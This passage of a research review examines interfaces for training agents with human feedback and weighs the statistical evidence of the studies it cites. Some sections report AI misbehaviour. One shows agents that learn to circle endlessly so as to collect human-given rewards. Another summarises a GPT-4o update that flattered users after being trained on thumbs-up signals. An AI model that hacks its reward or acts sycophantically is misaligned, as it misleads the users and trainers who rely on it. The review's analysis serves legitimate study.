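A display can also show which actions the robot considers possible. Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght tested this with a nine-part assembly task in *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). Sixteen rules, such as "shaft before pendulum", governed the order of assembly. The researchers removed five of them, so the robot could get stuck with parts left over.

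Participants watched videos of the robot working and could click a button to ask why it had chosen a part. For half of them, the answer listed the parts already in place and the parts that could come next. The others always got the answer "I am programmed to select this object." When the robot got stuck, participants taught it by picking one of three instructions, only one of which was correct. They had to do this three times to complete the task.

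Eighteen of the 21 people who saw the lists taught only correct instructions, compared with nine of the 21 who did not see them. Bagheri and colleagues report no significance test, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.009. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot or satisfaction with the explanations, so these ratings would not have shown the improvement, as was also the case with Lee and colleagues' delivery and skateboard robots.

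The lists may have helped by teaching people the task. Someone who reads that the separator can follow the square pegs has a strong hint that "square pegs before separator" is the right instruction. None of the participants had a relevant background, so they could have benefited from such hints without learning much about what the robot lacked. The researchers discarded 29 of the 71 sessions, including those in which the person never clicked the button, so the result applies only to people who use the explanations. The robot's answers drew on knowledge acquired before the experiment, and Bagheri and colleagues left explanations during learning for future work.

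### Two graphs above a Tetris game

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues tested whether people would train an agent longer and better if they could see how uncertain it was or how well it was doing. These two signals are more general than the displays described so far, which concerned particular actions. Li, Whiteson and colleagues later published a longer analysis of the same experiment.

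Participants trained a TAMER agent, which learns to predict the trainer's marks, to play Tetris. They pressed one key for a good placement of a piece and another for a bad one, as often as they liked over seven days. The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed data from 51, after removing those who never started or who trained more than one agent by mistake. They had assigned people at random to three interfaces:

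- The control group of 16 saw only the game.
- The uncertainty group of 19 also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement.
- The performance group of 16 saw a similar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

The learning algorithm was the same for everyone and used neither graph, so the graphs could affect the agent only through the trainer. To measure what the agents had learned, the researchers saved each one's policy every 200 steps (a step is the placement of one piece) and had it play 20 games without a trainer.

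| | Control | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 128% more (p = 0.05) | 220% more (p < 0.02) |
| Steps trained | – | 274% more (p = 0.076) | 565% more (p < 0.01) |
| Presses of a feedback key | – | 390% more (p = 0.016) | 165% more (p = 0.034) |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 (p = 0.24) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) |

Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but the rate of feedback differed. Based on these averages, the uncertainty group pressed a key about 30% more often per step than the control group, while the performance group did so less than half as often.

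Li and colleagues conclude that the performance graph improved the agents and the uncertainty graph made them worse. The averages differ in those directions, but neither difference is statistically significant. The p-values come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them to about 0.5. The researchers add that the performance group was consistently ahead during training and the uncertainty group consistently behind, but this adds little evidence because the same few dozen agents produced every point on the curves. The experiment shows quite clearly that the graphs changed people's behaviour, but not whether they changed what the agents learned.

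It also shows that more feedback does not guarantee a better agent. The uncertainty group gave by far the most feedback, yet its agents had the lowest average score. Timing may be part of the reason, since the agents made all their progress in roughly the first 600 steps and much of the additional feedback came after that.

### Did people train the agent or the graph?

Li and colleagues explain their results with a saying about organisations, "you get what you measure". They think people who saw the agent's score tried to raise it, and people who saw its uncertainty tried to lower it, sometimes by giving feedback they did not really mean.

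The uncertainty measure made this easy. It depends on how far the current state $s_c$ is from the three most similar states in which the agent has already received feedback:

$$U(s_c) = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the most similar of these states, $d_2$ to the next and $d_3$ to the third. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 17.5. Once the trainer presses either key, the current state counts as one that has received feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20 and the uncertainty drops to 6. Wrong feedback lowers the bar exactly as much as right feedback. The graph therefore showed how close the current state was to states that had received feedback, but not whether the agent had learned the right placements.

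To test their explanation, the researchers looked at which Tetris boards people gave feedback on. They reduced the 46 numbers that describe a board to two. The first mainly reflected the stack's height and number of holes. The second showed whether the stack was higher in the middle, like an "n", or at the sides, like a "u". After about 300 steps, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of shapes than the others, including many n-shaped stacks. The performance group concentrated on fairly level ones. Within the uncertainty group, trainers with more focused feedback had better agents.

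This fits the explanation, but it also fits others. People who press a key far more often will cover more kinds of state, whatever their motive. A badly trained agent also builds odd stacks, so poor play could have caused the scattered feedback instead of resulting from it. The graph was meant to draw attention to unfamiliar states, so a wide spread is not a fault in itself. The researchers compared the spreads by eye and did not report a statistical test of the difference.

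Li and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether careless marks could explain the lower scores. They took the control group's recorded training and added random marks to some of the steps that had received none. With marks added to 25% of those steps, the agents had about the same final score and average uncertainty as the uncertainty group's agents. After the first 400 steps, however, the real agents' uncertainty was lower than in this simulation, and adding marks to 50% of the steps matched it better. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more careless once the agent stopped improving. The simulation shows that random marks could lower scores this much, but it doesn't show that people gave such marks. The gap in scores it reproduces may also be due to chance.

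In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on empathy in a questionnaire trained agents that performed worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have felt more need to relieve the agent's apparent doubt. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested, so it could easily be a coincidence.

Li and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Asking trainers why they pressed a key, or comparing their marks with an expert player's, would help to test it. If people did press keys just to lower the bar, uncertainty could still be worth displaying in a different form. Erskine and colleagues' agents learned well by asking about the actions they were most uncertain about, but their simulated trainers had no bar to lower. A bar that fell only when marks for similar placements agreed would be harder to lower by pressing keys at random. Li and colleagues also warn against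 making trainers feel they have to judge states they have no strong opinion about. An "I don't know" button like the one on Koert and colleagues' screen would give them an alternative.

A graph of the score is safer, since a trainer who wants to raise the score has to make the agent play better. But, like a reward display, the graph doesn't show which placements the agent gets wrong.

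## Showing the teacher the whole learned policy

A map of the whole policy would show a trainer where the agent goes wrong. To measure how much such a map helps, researchers could have two groups train the same agent with the same "right" and "wrong" buttons, and let both choose which states to judge. One group would see the policy as an arrow in every state, redrawn after each judgment, and the other would see only the agent's actions. The researchers would count the judgments each trainer made before the policy stopped changing and check whether the final policy was good.

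No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes mainly from studies in which people taught by demonstration. In most of these studies, the people who saw more of the policy also got something else, such as advice or the ability to edit the policy, so the benefit of seeing it has to be separated from the effect of these additions.

### Red and green paths

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) came closest to testing a full map. Thirty people with no background in robotics taught a small robot arm to move through a flat maze with two obstacles and reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone. They taught it by guiding the arm along a path by hand. After each demonstration, the software fitted a statistical model to all the paths so far, so it could generate a path from a new starting point.

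The display drew the path the robot would now take from each of 140 points in the start zone. Paths that reached the goal safely were green and the rest were red, so a teacher could see which part of the zone needed another demonstration. The researchers scored teaching by its efficiency:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{share of starting points from which the robot succeeds}}{\text{number of demonstrations}}$$

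A robot that succeeds from 126 of the 140 points after six demonstrations scores 0.9/6 = 15%. Once a robot reached a 90% success rate, the researchers ignored any further demonstrations.

| Condition | Median efficiency |
|---|---|
| No display | 7.6% |
| Display | 13.4% |
| Display and teaching rules | 14.0% |

The display significantly raised efficiency, both without the rules (p = 0.006) and with them (p = 0.017). Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, an increase of 76%. Without the display, people tended to stop too early and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well, while with it everyone came close to a perfect success rate.

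The rules told teachers to start in one place and work outwards, towards the area with the most red paths. Adding these rules to the display made no significant difference (p = 0.80), so the display's benefit did not depend on them. However, everyone taught under all three conditions, and the researchers do not report varying the order. If the condition without the display always came first, some of the improvement may be due to practice with the robot.

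The colours also showed teachers which paths were bad. With a plain map, which would have shown only where each path went, teachers would have had to find the bad ones themselves. That would be easy in a small maze, but much harder in a task where a bad action looks like a good one.

### Five plants out of a hundred

In a second experiment, Sena and Howard used a task too large for such a map. They recruited 36 workers at a plant nursery to teach a full-sized robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds, so watching it try every plant would have taken over 40 minutes.

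The researchers divided the workers into four groups of nine, which differed in what they saw of the robot's behaviour while teaching. Everyone taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes each time.

| What the teacher saw during teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants the robot could not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
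| Attempts at plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempts at the four corners and the centre, after each demonstration | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The last two columns are totals for each group. Teachers who saw the five fixed tests were significantly more efficient than each of the other groups (p < 0.001). The reported improvement of about 169% is again a ratio, and the actual increase over the average of the other groups was 68%. The five tests showed how well the robot could handle plants that nobody had demonstrated, which repeating the last demonstration did not. Repeating it may still have helped people notice when they had demonstrated the wrong plant.

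The last column shows a worse result for the most efficient group. If the totals cover all 27 sessions in each group, its robots still could not handle about 31 of the 100 plants at the end of a session, compared with about 18 for robots whose teachers saw nothing. The efficiency score favours teachers who stop early, because the first few demonstrations usually teach the most. For example, one demonstration that leads to a 40% success rate scores 40%, while six that lead to 90% score 15%.

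Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either stopped too soon or ran out of time. The tests took about two minutes after every demonstration, which is a lot in a 15-minute session. The experiment shows that seeing a well-chosen sample of the policy can make each demonstration more useful, but not that it produces a better robot in the same time. A map that a computer draws instantly would avoid most of the testing time.

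People who chose their own tests did little better than people who saw nothing. Some may not use such an option at all, as Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) found with a virtual kitchen in *Train your robot in AR*. Participants wore augmented-reality glasses, which add computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. They showed a virtual robot how to use appliances, for example by heating milk in a microwave. The robot stated what it had learned and asked whether the same appliance would work for other foods. Participants could also ask the robot to prepare something and watch a transparent copy of it act out its plan.

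Only 20 of the 33 people in the analysis asked for a plan. They made 84 requests, and the robot acted out a complete plan for fewer than a quarter of them. For more than half, it found no plan because it had not generalised far enough from what people had taught it. These failures could have helped teachers choose what to demonstrate next, but one teacher complained that the robot did not explain why plans failed.

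People who demonstrated more kinds of appliance trained robots with higher knowledge scores (ρ = 0.85), but the scoring formula itself rewarded breadth. The study also had no comparison group that taught without the robot's plans, so it does not show that seeing them improved teaching. It is more useful as a warning that teachers may ignore a display they have to ask for.

### Watching Pac-Man make mistakes

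Showing teachers the policy can help only if it changes what they teach. Zang, Tian and colleagues (2010) looked for this change in *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, in which 20 people taught an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man with nine dots and one ghost.

Ten people demonstrated 30 games in a row without seeing the agent play. It then practised for 60 games by itself. The other ten demonstrated 15 games, the agent practised for 30 games out of sight, and they then watched it play the remaining 45. If it made a mistake, they could rewind the game and play on from there themselves, up to 15 times. The researchers turned off random exploration while people watched, so every move they saw came from the learned policy.

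The people who watched gave fewer demonstrations, on average 24 versus 30, yet their agents scored higher at the end (p = 0.023). The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The researchers also compared the groups at many points in training, and after the difference first appeared, it was not always significant. The evidence for better agents is therefore fairly weak.

The evidence that people changed their teaching is more detailed. Zang and colleagues compared the moves each person made in the same states before and after watching. People whose agents had started badly changed their moves the most, and the agent's early performance accounted for 83% of the variation in the amount of change. Watching also gave people a better idea of what they had taught. All ten people who watched could estimate how well the final agent would play, while half of those who had not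 watched said they could not.

Still, the group that watched the agent also had the advantage of rewinding, which let them start a demonstration just before the agent's mistake, in a state that a competent player might never reach. A third group that watched the agent but started every demonstration from the beginning of a game could separate the effect of watching from the effect of rewinding. Even the people who watched saw only the states that came up in play, not the full policy.

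### Seeing the policy and getting advice

A teacher can see that a robot fails but not know how to fix it. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) tested a policy display and advice, separately and together. Their 48 participants taught a robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil. They divided each task into skills, such as "go to the sand bucket", then demonstrated each skill once by moving the arm.

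An augmented-reality headset showed an animated robot carrying out a learned skill in the real room. The headset could show one skill applied to up to four objects at once, so a teacher who had demonstrated scooping sand could also see what the robot would do at the bins of lime and manure. ChatGPT-4o, a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), gave advice on the list of skills and on each demonstration.

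The researchers then tested the robots on familiar tasks, on new ones and with the objects moved. The table shows the average share of each task that the robots completed.

| | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No augmented reality** | 19.3% | 31.3% |
| **Augmented reality** | 31.9% | 55.6% |

Combining augmented reality with advice was significantly better than augmented reality alone (p = 0.009), advice alone (p = 0.007) or neither (p < 0.001). Augmented reality alone was 12.6 percentage points better than neither, but the researchers do not report this difference as significant. All participants could also replay skills on the real robot, so the study measures what a quicker and broader view of the policy adds to replay.

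If the effects of the two aids had just added up, the combined group would have reached about 44%. The extra 12 points suggest that each aid made the other more useful. Advice on the list of skills could help people define a skill that works for every bin, and the animation could show whether it did. But the researchers did not test for this interaction, and people with both aids spent longer teaching than people with neither or with augmented reality alone.

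People with both aids also predicted their robot's performance more accurately than people with neither (p = 0.011). Comments on individual demonstrations seem to have contributed little, since people who used them more did not get better robots. The model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that were not there.

When the display is in words, it is also unclear what caused the benefit. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people teach a simulated car to race. All of them could demonstrate with a game controller and test the car from any point on the track. Half could also type instructions, such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned these instructions into the structure of a policy, and the demonstrations set its parameters. The people who could type instructions also saw a plain-English summary of the car's strategy.

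On the training track, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, but the group with instructions used 44% less demonstration data (p = 0.020). Their cars were also significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

This advantage could have come from the instructions, the structured policy or the summary. The researchers reused the participants' data to train cars without the instructions or without the structured policy, and both versions did worse. No group gave instructions without seeing the summary, so the summary's effect on teaching is unknown.

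One participant used the summary directly. It described sharp corners with a variable called "border", and the participant then told the car to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4. This let the participant change the policy precisely without seeing any code. But the summary describes only the policy's structure and some fixed numbers, so two cars with the same summary can drive differently. The group that saw the summary did not expect significantly better results on new tracks than the other group did, although their cars were faster there.

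### Seeing the policy and editing it

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, studied the effect of seeing a policy separately from the effect of changing it. Fifty people played a cooking game with an AI partner, four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but mixed dishes earned more points and were easier to make together.

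Each of the five groups had ten people. For four of the groups, the partner's policy was a decision tree. The researchers trained the policy directly as a tree, so the tree was the actual policy, not a simplified copy.

| Group | Saw the tree between rounds | What could change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Yes | The participant |
| Automatic learning | Yes | Five minutes of training on recent play |
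| Viewing | Yes | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | No | Nothing |
| Neural network | No tree to see | Nothing |

The viewing and hidden-tree groups had the same partner, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the policy. Their scores did not differ significantly in either kitchen. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The trees also had only two or three endpoints, so players might have worked out the partner's habits after a round or two without help.

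This result provides little evidence about training, because the viewing group could adapt their own play but had no way to improve the partner. The editing group could add questions to the tree, change its actions and adjust their probabilities. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, they scored significantly higher than both the viewing and hidden-tree groups (p < 0.05). In the other kitchen, editing brought no significant advantage.

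People who were familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in the optional kitchen. Ratings of the editing interface also varied widely, averaging 58 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 28. A readable policy may therefore be much less useful to someone who has never seen a decision tree.

Editing also did not make up for a weaker partner in the forced kitchen. People who played with the neural network, which had earned higher scores in training than the trees, did better there than the editing group (p < 0.001). In the optional kitchen, the difference between the two groups was not significant. A designer who chooses a small tree because people can read it may have to accept a worse policy at the start.

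Editing a policy is much more powerful than pressing a feedback button, because changing one endpoint of a tree changes the agent's action in every state that leads there, while a "wrong" mark may change only one action value. Paleja and colleagues therefore show that people can sometimes improve a policy they can read and rewrite, but not that reading it would improve their praise and criticism.

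### From demonstrations to judgements

The results from demonstrations may not carry over to praise and criticism either, because a demonstration shows the agent the right action, while a judgement only tells it whether the action it took was right. On the four-square lake, a teacher who sees the wrong arrow in C can demonstrate "right" once. A trainer who marks "up" as wrong leaves the agent with three other moves to try. If only one is right and the agent tries them in random order, finding and confirming it takes an average of three correct marks, including the first. With nine actions, as in the Racetrack game, it takes 5.5. A robot arm can take infinitely many paths through a maze, so a trainer can see from a red path where the problem is but can't use praise or criticism to show the arm the solution.

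In the maze, teachers without the display never saw the robot move by itself. But trainers who give evaluative feedback already see the agent act, so the same display would give them less new information.

However, a map could affect judgements in a way that it does not affect demonstrations. Praise and criticism can depend on what the trainer expects of the agent, as with the virtual dog, while the right path through the maze is the same whatever the robot was about to do.

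The red and green colours would make little sense for evaluative feedback. To colour the paths, the software would need a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and the robot could then learn from that without a trainer. A map for evaluative feedback would have to show what the agent will do and let the trainer judge it.

The closest experiment to use human judgements collected them as preferences. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with experience of reinforcement learning to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each person gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, in varying order. With the standard tool, people watched two video clips at a time and said which was better. The other tool arranged all the sampled behaviours in a ring-shaped chart, with similar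 ones next to each other. People could pick two groups from the chart and say which was better, and lines showed which behaviours they had already compared.

With the chart, people gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and a slightly smaller share of them were wrong (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The trained robots' average reward was 61% higher with the chart (1,043 compared with 648), but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Several participants said they liked having an overview, though some found the chart more mentally demanding.

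The chart shows only samples of behaviour, and people have to select a sample to see what it looks like, so it is not a full map of the policy. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effect of comparing groups, which produces several preferences from one decision. The researchers told people to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so most of their comparisons did not come from exploring the chart.

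Kompatscher and colleagues tried to separate these effects with simulated trainers on six tasks. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, trainers who compared groups picked by the software did worse than those who compared pairs. Trainers who picked their own groups did significantly better than those who used the software's groups (p < 0.001), and somewhat better than those who compared pairs (p = 0.08). This suggests that an overview helps mainly by letting people choose informative comparisons. However, the simulated trainers chose using each behaviour's true reward, while a person has to work out from the chart and clips which behaviours are worth comparing.

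## Showing the trainer what an update changed

A map of the current policy shows what the agent would do now, but not what it would have done before the trainer's last feedback. To spot a change, the trainer has to remember the old map. That may be possible with the classroom robot's five answers, but it is hardly possible with 64 arrows. A comparison display avoids this by showing the old and new policies side by side, or only the states where they differ.

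People are poor at noticing such changes through use alone. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in Civil War portraits with face-recognition software. From one search to the next, the software sometimes switched between an old model, which returned an average of 378 possible matches, and a new one, which returned 20. People had to say whether the model had changed since their last search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though the screen showed the number of results for both searches. Most searches used a different portrait, so people could easily attribute a difference in the results to the photo. A trainer has the same problem when an agent starts each episode in a new place.

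### How feedback can make a policy worse

Even sensible feedback can harm a policy. MacGlashan et al. and Chuang et al. cite earlier research in which agents treated people's feedback as rewards to collect and learned to go round in circles.

The four-square lake shows how this happens. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the treasure and −0.5 for every step away from it, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that goes from A through B and D to the treasure collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An agent that steps from A to B and back collects 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on the first round trip, and 0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89 if it repeats the trip forever. Circling therefore gives a higher total than finishing, so an agent that maximizes the total never reaches the treasure, even though each mark was reasonable. TAMER avoids this problem because it does not add up future marks.

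OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update combined several changes, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the training rewards, and OpenAI thinks that together they caused the harm. Results on its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy.

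### What people believe their feedback did

Trainers may not notice that an update has failed, because an agent can seem to learn when it hasn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these studies, the robot could not learn from the lessons, but its gaze and scripted movements gave the impression that it did, and people adapted their teaching to it.

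But people do not always err on the optimistic side. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of photos in which a program had supposedly marked the human faces. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected its mistakes and believed it was learning from them, while the rest only said whether each result was right. People generally noticed the direction of the change. But those who made corrections thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less than the others did (both p < 0.01), even when it was improving. Correcting a mistake takes effort, which may make the mistake more memorable.

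The same researchers returned to this question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). This time the program's accuracy was about 80% in every round, so any change in accuracy that people perceived was imaginary.

| Task | People | Estimated accuracy from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in photos | 107 | Fell |
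| Telling history texts from computer science texts | 144 | Rose |
| The same texts, with the order varied | 94 | Rose |

In the photo task, people who corrected the program saw a more negative change than those who only marked its results right or wrong (p < 0.05). The differences in estimated accuracy and trust were not significant. Whether people believed the program was updating also made no significant difference.

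In the text tasks, even people who gave no feedback, and had no reason to expect updates, thought the program had improved, so a belief that feedback helps cannot fully explain the result. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is an obvious error, whereas which words best reveal a text's subject is partly a matter of opinion, so people may have come to agree with the program's choices. But the text program also displayed the words behind its decisions, while the photo program gave no reasons, and the experiments can't show which difference was responsible. Neither program was a reinforcement-learning agent, but a trainer could misjudge an agent's update in either direction for similar reasons.

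### Finding where two policies disagree

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a way to compare two agents directly. They call a state a disagreement state if the two policies choose different actions there:

$$\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$$

For a small table, software can check every row. For a larger task, their method searches for disagreements during play:

1. One agent plays, and at each step the software checks what the other would do.
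2. When they disagree, the other agent takes over for a few moves. The software records where it ends up, then returns to the disagreement and lets the first agent continue.
3. The agents swap roles, because the one in control determines which states come up.
4. The software ranks the disagreements and shows the top five as video clips, with both agents on screen.

The ranking depends on where the two agents end up:

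$$I = |V(s_1) - V(s_2)|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the agents reach after the same number of moves. $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A disagreement therefore ranks high if $V$ is much higher for one end state than for the other.

Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The study compared them with clips from an older method that picks important moments for each agent separately, much like a list of critical states. Two good agents may act alike at such moments, so their clips can hide the difference between them. One clip also made the best agent look indecisive as it hopped between logs. People who saw the disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs, but they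 were no more confident or satisfied.

A second study asked 45 people about differences in driving style, and the results were less clear. The disagreement clips did significantly better for one pair of agents, mainly because the older method's clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. All the agents in both studies had finished training, so neither study tested an update based on a participant's own feedback.

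### Four changes in 64 cells

A trainer needs to know more than how many actions an update changed. In a hypothetical grid of 64 cells, for example, an agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 3 for crossing lava. An update leaves its action unchanged in 60 cells, or 93.75%. In three of the other four, the agent now takes a shortcut that saves two steps, a gain of 0.2 points. In the fourth, the shortcut also saves two steps but crosses lava, for a net loss of 2.8 points.

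Three of the four changes are improvements, but if the agent passes through all four cells equally often, it loses a net 2.2 points for every four passes. It would have to use the good shortcuts 14 times to make up for each lava crossing.

A trainer who checked ten cells at random would have only a 16% chance of including the bad one. A trainer who watched both policies play would see the lava crossing only if the route went through that cell. A list of the cells where the two policies differ would have only four entries and would always include the bad one.

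Amitai and Amir's ranking would not put the lava change first, though. Their formula compares only the states the agent reaches a few moves later, so it ignores the points already lost in the lava. By then the agent is two steps ahead, just as it is after a good shortcut, and all four changes get about the same score. The problem is less serious in Frogger, where a frog that gets run over presumably ends up in a worse state. A designer could add the points gained and lost along the way, but the software would then need access to the scoring rule.

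### Testing comparisons during training

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat gave their software that knowledge and tested comparisons on people who were correcting an agent. The agent moved around a grid collecting balls. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these scores and practised the game first.

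The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights on the balls and hazards. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play a board and replaced any action they disagreed with. The software then chose, from a set of these policies close to the current one, the policy that matched the most corrections so far:

$$\text{Agree}(\tilde\pi) = \sum_{(s,\,a_p)} \mathbf{1}[\,\tilde\pi(s) = a_p\,]$$

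Here $a_p$ is the action the participant preferred in state $s$, and $\tilde\pi(s)$ is the candidate policy's most likely action there. The sum covers only the corrected steps, so a candidate can match every correction and still get wrong some steps the participant had been happy with.

The researchers told participants that updates could help or harm. The analysis covered 280 people in four conditions:

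| Condition | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 boards, picked at random |
| Largest difference | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

People who saw a demonstration could accept the new policy or keep the old one. Those without one got every update automatically.

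Across all 18 boards, people in the largest-difference condition ended up with the better of the two policies significantly more often than any other group. The researchers then compared this condition with the same-board condition, separating updates that helped from those that did harm:

| Percentage of correct choices | Same board | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
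| Harmful updates, judged across boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

Both differences are significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.0002). The tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made several, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low. The gap for harmful updates is still large.

The same-board group judged only 42% of harmful updates correctly, which is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that updates help. But the software had picked each update because it fitted corrections that included those on the board people were watching, so the update was likely to look good there. In the group without demonstrations, updates improved the score on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons but improved the score across boards in only 65%, so in at least 9% of comparisons the update helped on the corrected board without helping overall.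 Someone who accepted such an update may have judged the demonstration correctly. The study also doesn't show how often people accept updates without seeing any evidence, because the group without demonstrations could not reject them.

Better choices led to higher-scoring agents. Across the 18 boards, the final agents averaged 9.77 points in the largest-difference condition, 9.02 with random boards (p = 0.037) and 8.11 with no demonstrations (p < 0.0001). The researchers report no significant difference in final scores between the largest-difference and same-board conditions.

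At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a cash bonus. People in the largest-difference condition chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02). It was also the only condition in which people who chose their agent had better agents than people who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). This suggests people in this condition had a better idea of how good their agent was.

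Designers relying on satisfaction ratings would have chosen a different display. Average ratings were similar for the same board (4.98), the largest difference (4.90) and random boards (4.61). When asked whether the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, people rated the same board significantly higher than the largest difference (5.06 against 4.55). The same board does show that change well, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave on other boards.

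The experiment measured how well people choose between updates, not how quickly a learning rule converges. The agent switched between ready-made policies instead of learning from the corrections as a TAMER or COACH agent would, and each switch could change its behaviour in many states at once. A single mark often changes none of a tabular TAMER agent's actions, so a demonstration after every mark would usually show two identical routes. Comparing policies after a batch of feedback would make more sense for such an agent.

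### Choosing a board without the scoring rule

The software needed the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. Like the red and green paths in the maze, this method is a poor fit for interactive training, where usually only the trainer knows what counts as good behaviour.

One substitute is the agents' own action values, which Amitai and Amir use in their ranking. But these values come from training, so wrong feedback distorts them too. If a trainer has mistakenly praised lava crossings, those crossings will have high values under the new policy, and the ranking may understate the damage.

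Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use action values for a different purpose: to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. In their example, a self-driving car can change lanes behind another car, which is safer, or speed up and pull in ahead of it. They treat a disagreement as a matter of preference if three conditions hold:

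- Both policies strongly favour their chosen actions.
- They value the current state about equally.
- After a few moves, each values its own outcome about as highly as the other does.

Asking a trainer to settle such cases could be useful, since the agents' values don't favour either side. However, an agent with badly distorted values may rate a bad outcome as highly as a good agent rates a good one, so the method could misclassify a fault as a preference.

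A designer could also count events instead of using scores. The software would run both policies on many boards, count the balls, lava crossings and steps, and show the boards where the counts differ most. The trainer would then decide which result is better. In the 64-cell example, a policy that crossed lava once would immediately stand out from one that never did. This idea is untested, and the designer would need to know in advance which events matter.

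Even with the right scoring rule, showing a single board can mislead the trainer. An update that gains 5 points on one board and loses 1 on each of the other 17 is worse overall, but the largest-difference display would show only the board that improved. Showing several boards would reduce this risk. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing the corrected board together with the largest-difference board.

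### Seeing the change in advance

A display can also show the effect of feedback before the trainer gives it. Chuang and colleagues tested this with 749 people who taught a virtual dog to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Everyone saw the dog's action values and policy as arrows, which changed after each piece of feedback. For about half of the participants, the arrows also changed while the participant dragged the feedback slider, before submitting the feedback.

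The preview's benefit was small. For dogs with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, successful training took an average of 22.0 steps with the preview and 25.2 without it. With only four tiles, people without the preview could still see the result of each mark immediately afterwards, so the preview could add little.

The task also shows that a trainer should not reject every update that makes the policy worse. The dog started on the tile next to its door and returned there each time it got home. To teach it what to do on the far tiles, people first had to teach it to walk away from the door, which meant turning some arrows the wrong way. A trainer who undid every such change would rarely get the dog past the first tile. The best teaching strategy included these changes and needed an average of 11 steps.

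## What a state-action display leaves hidden

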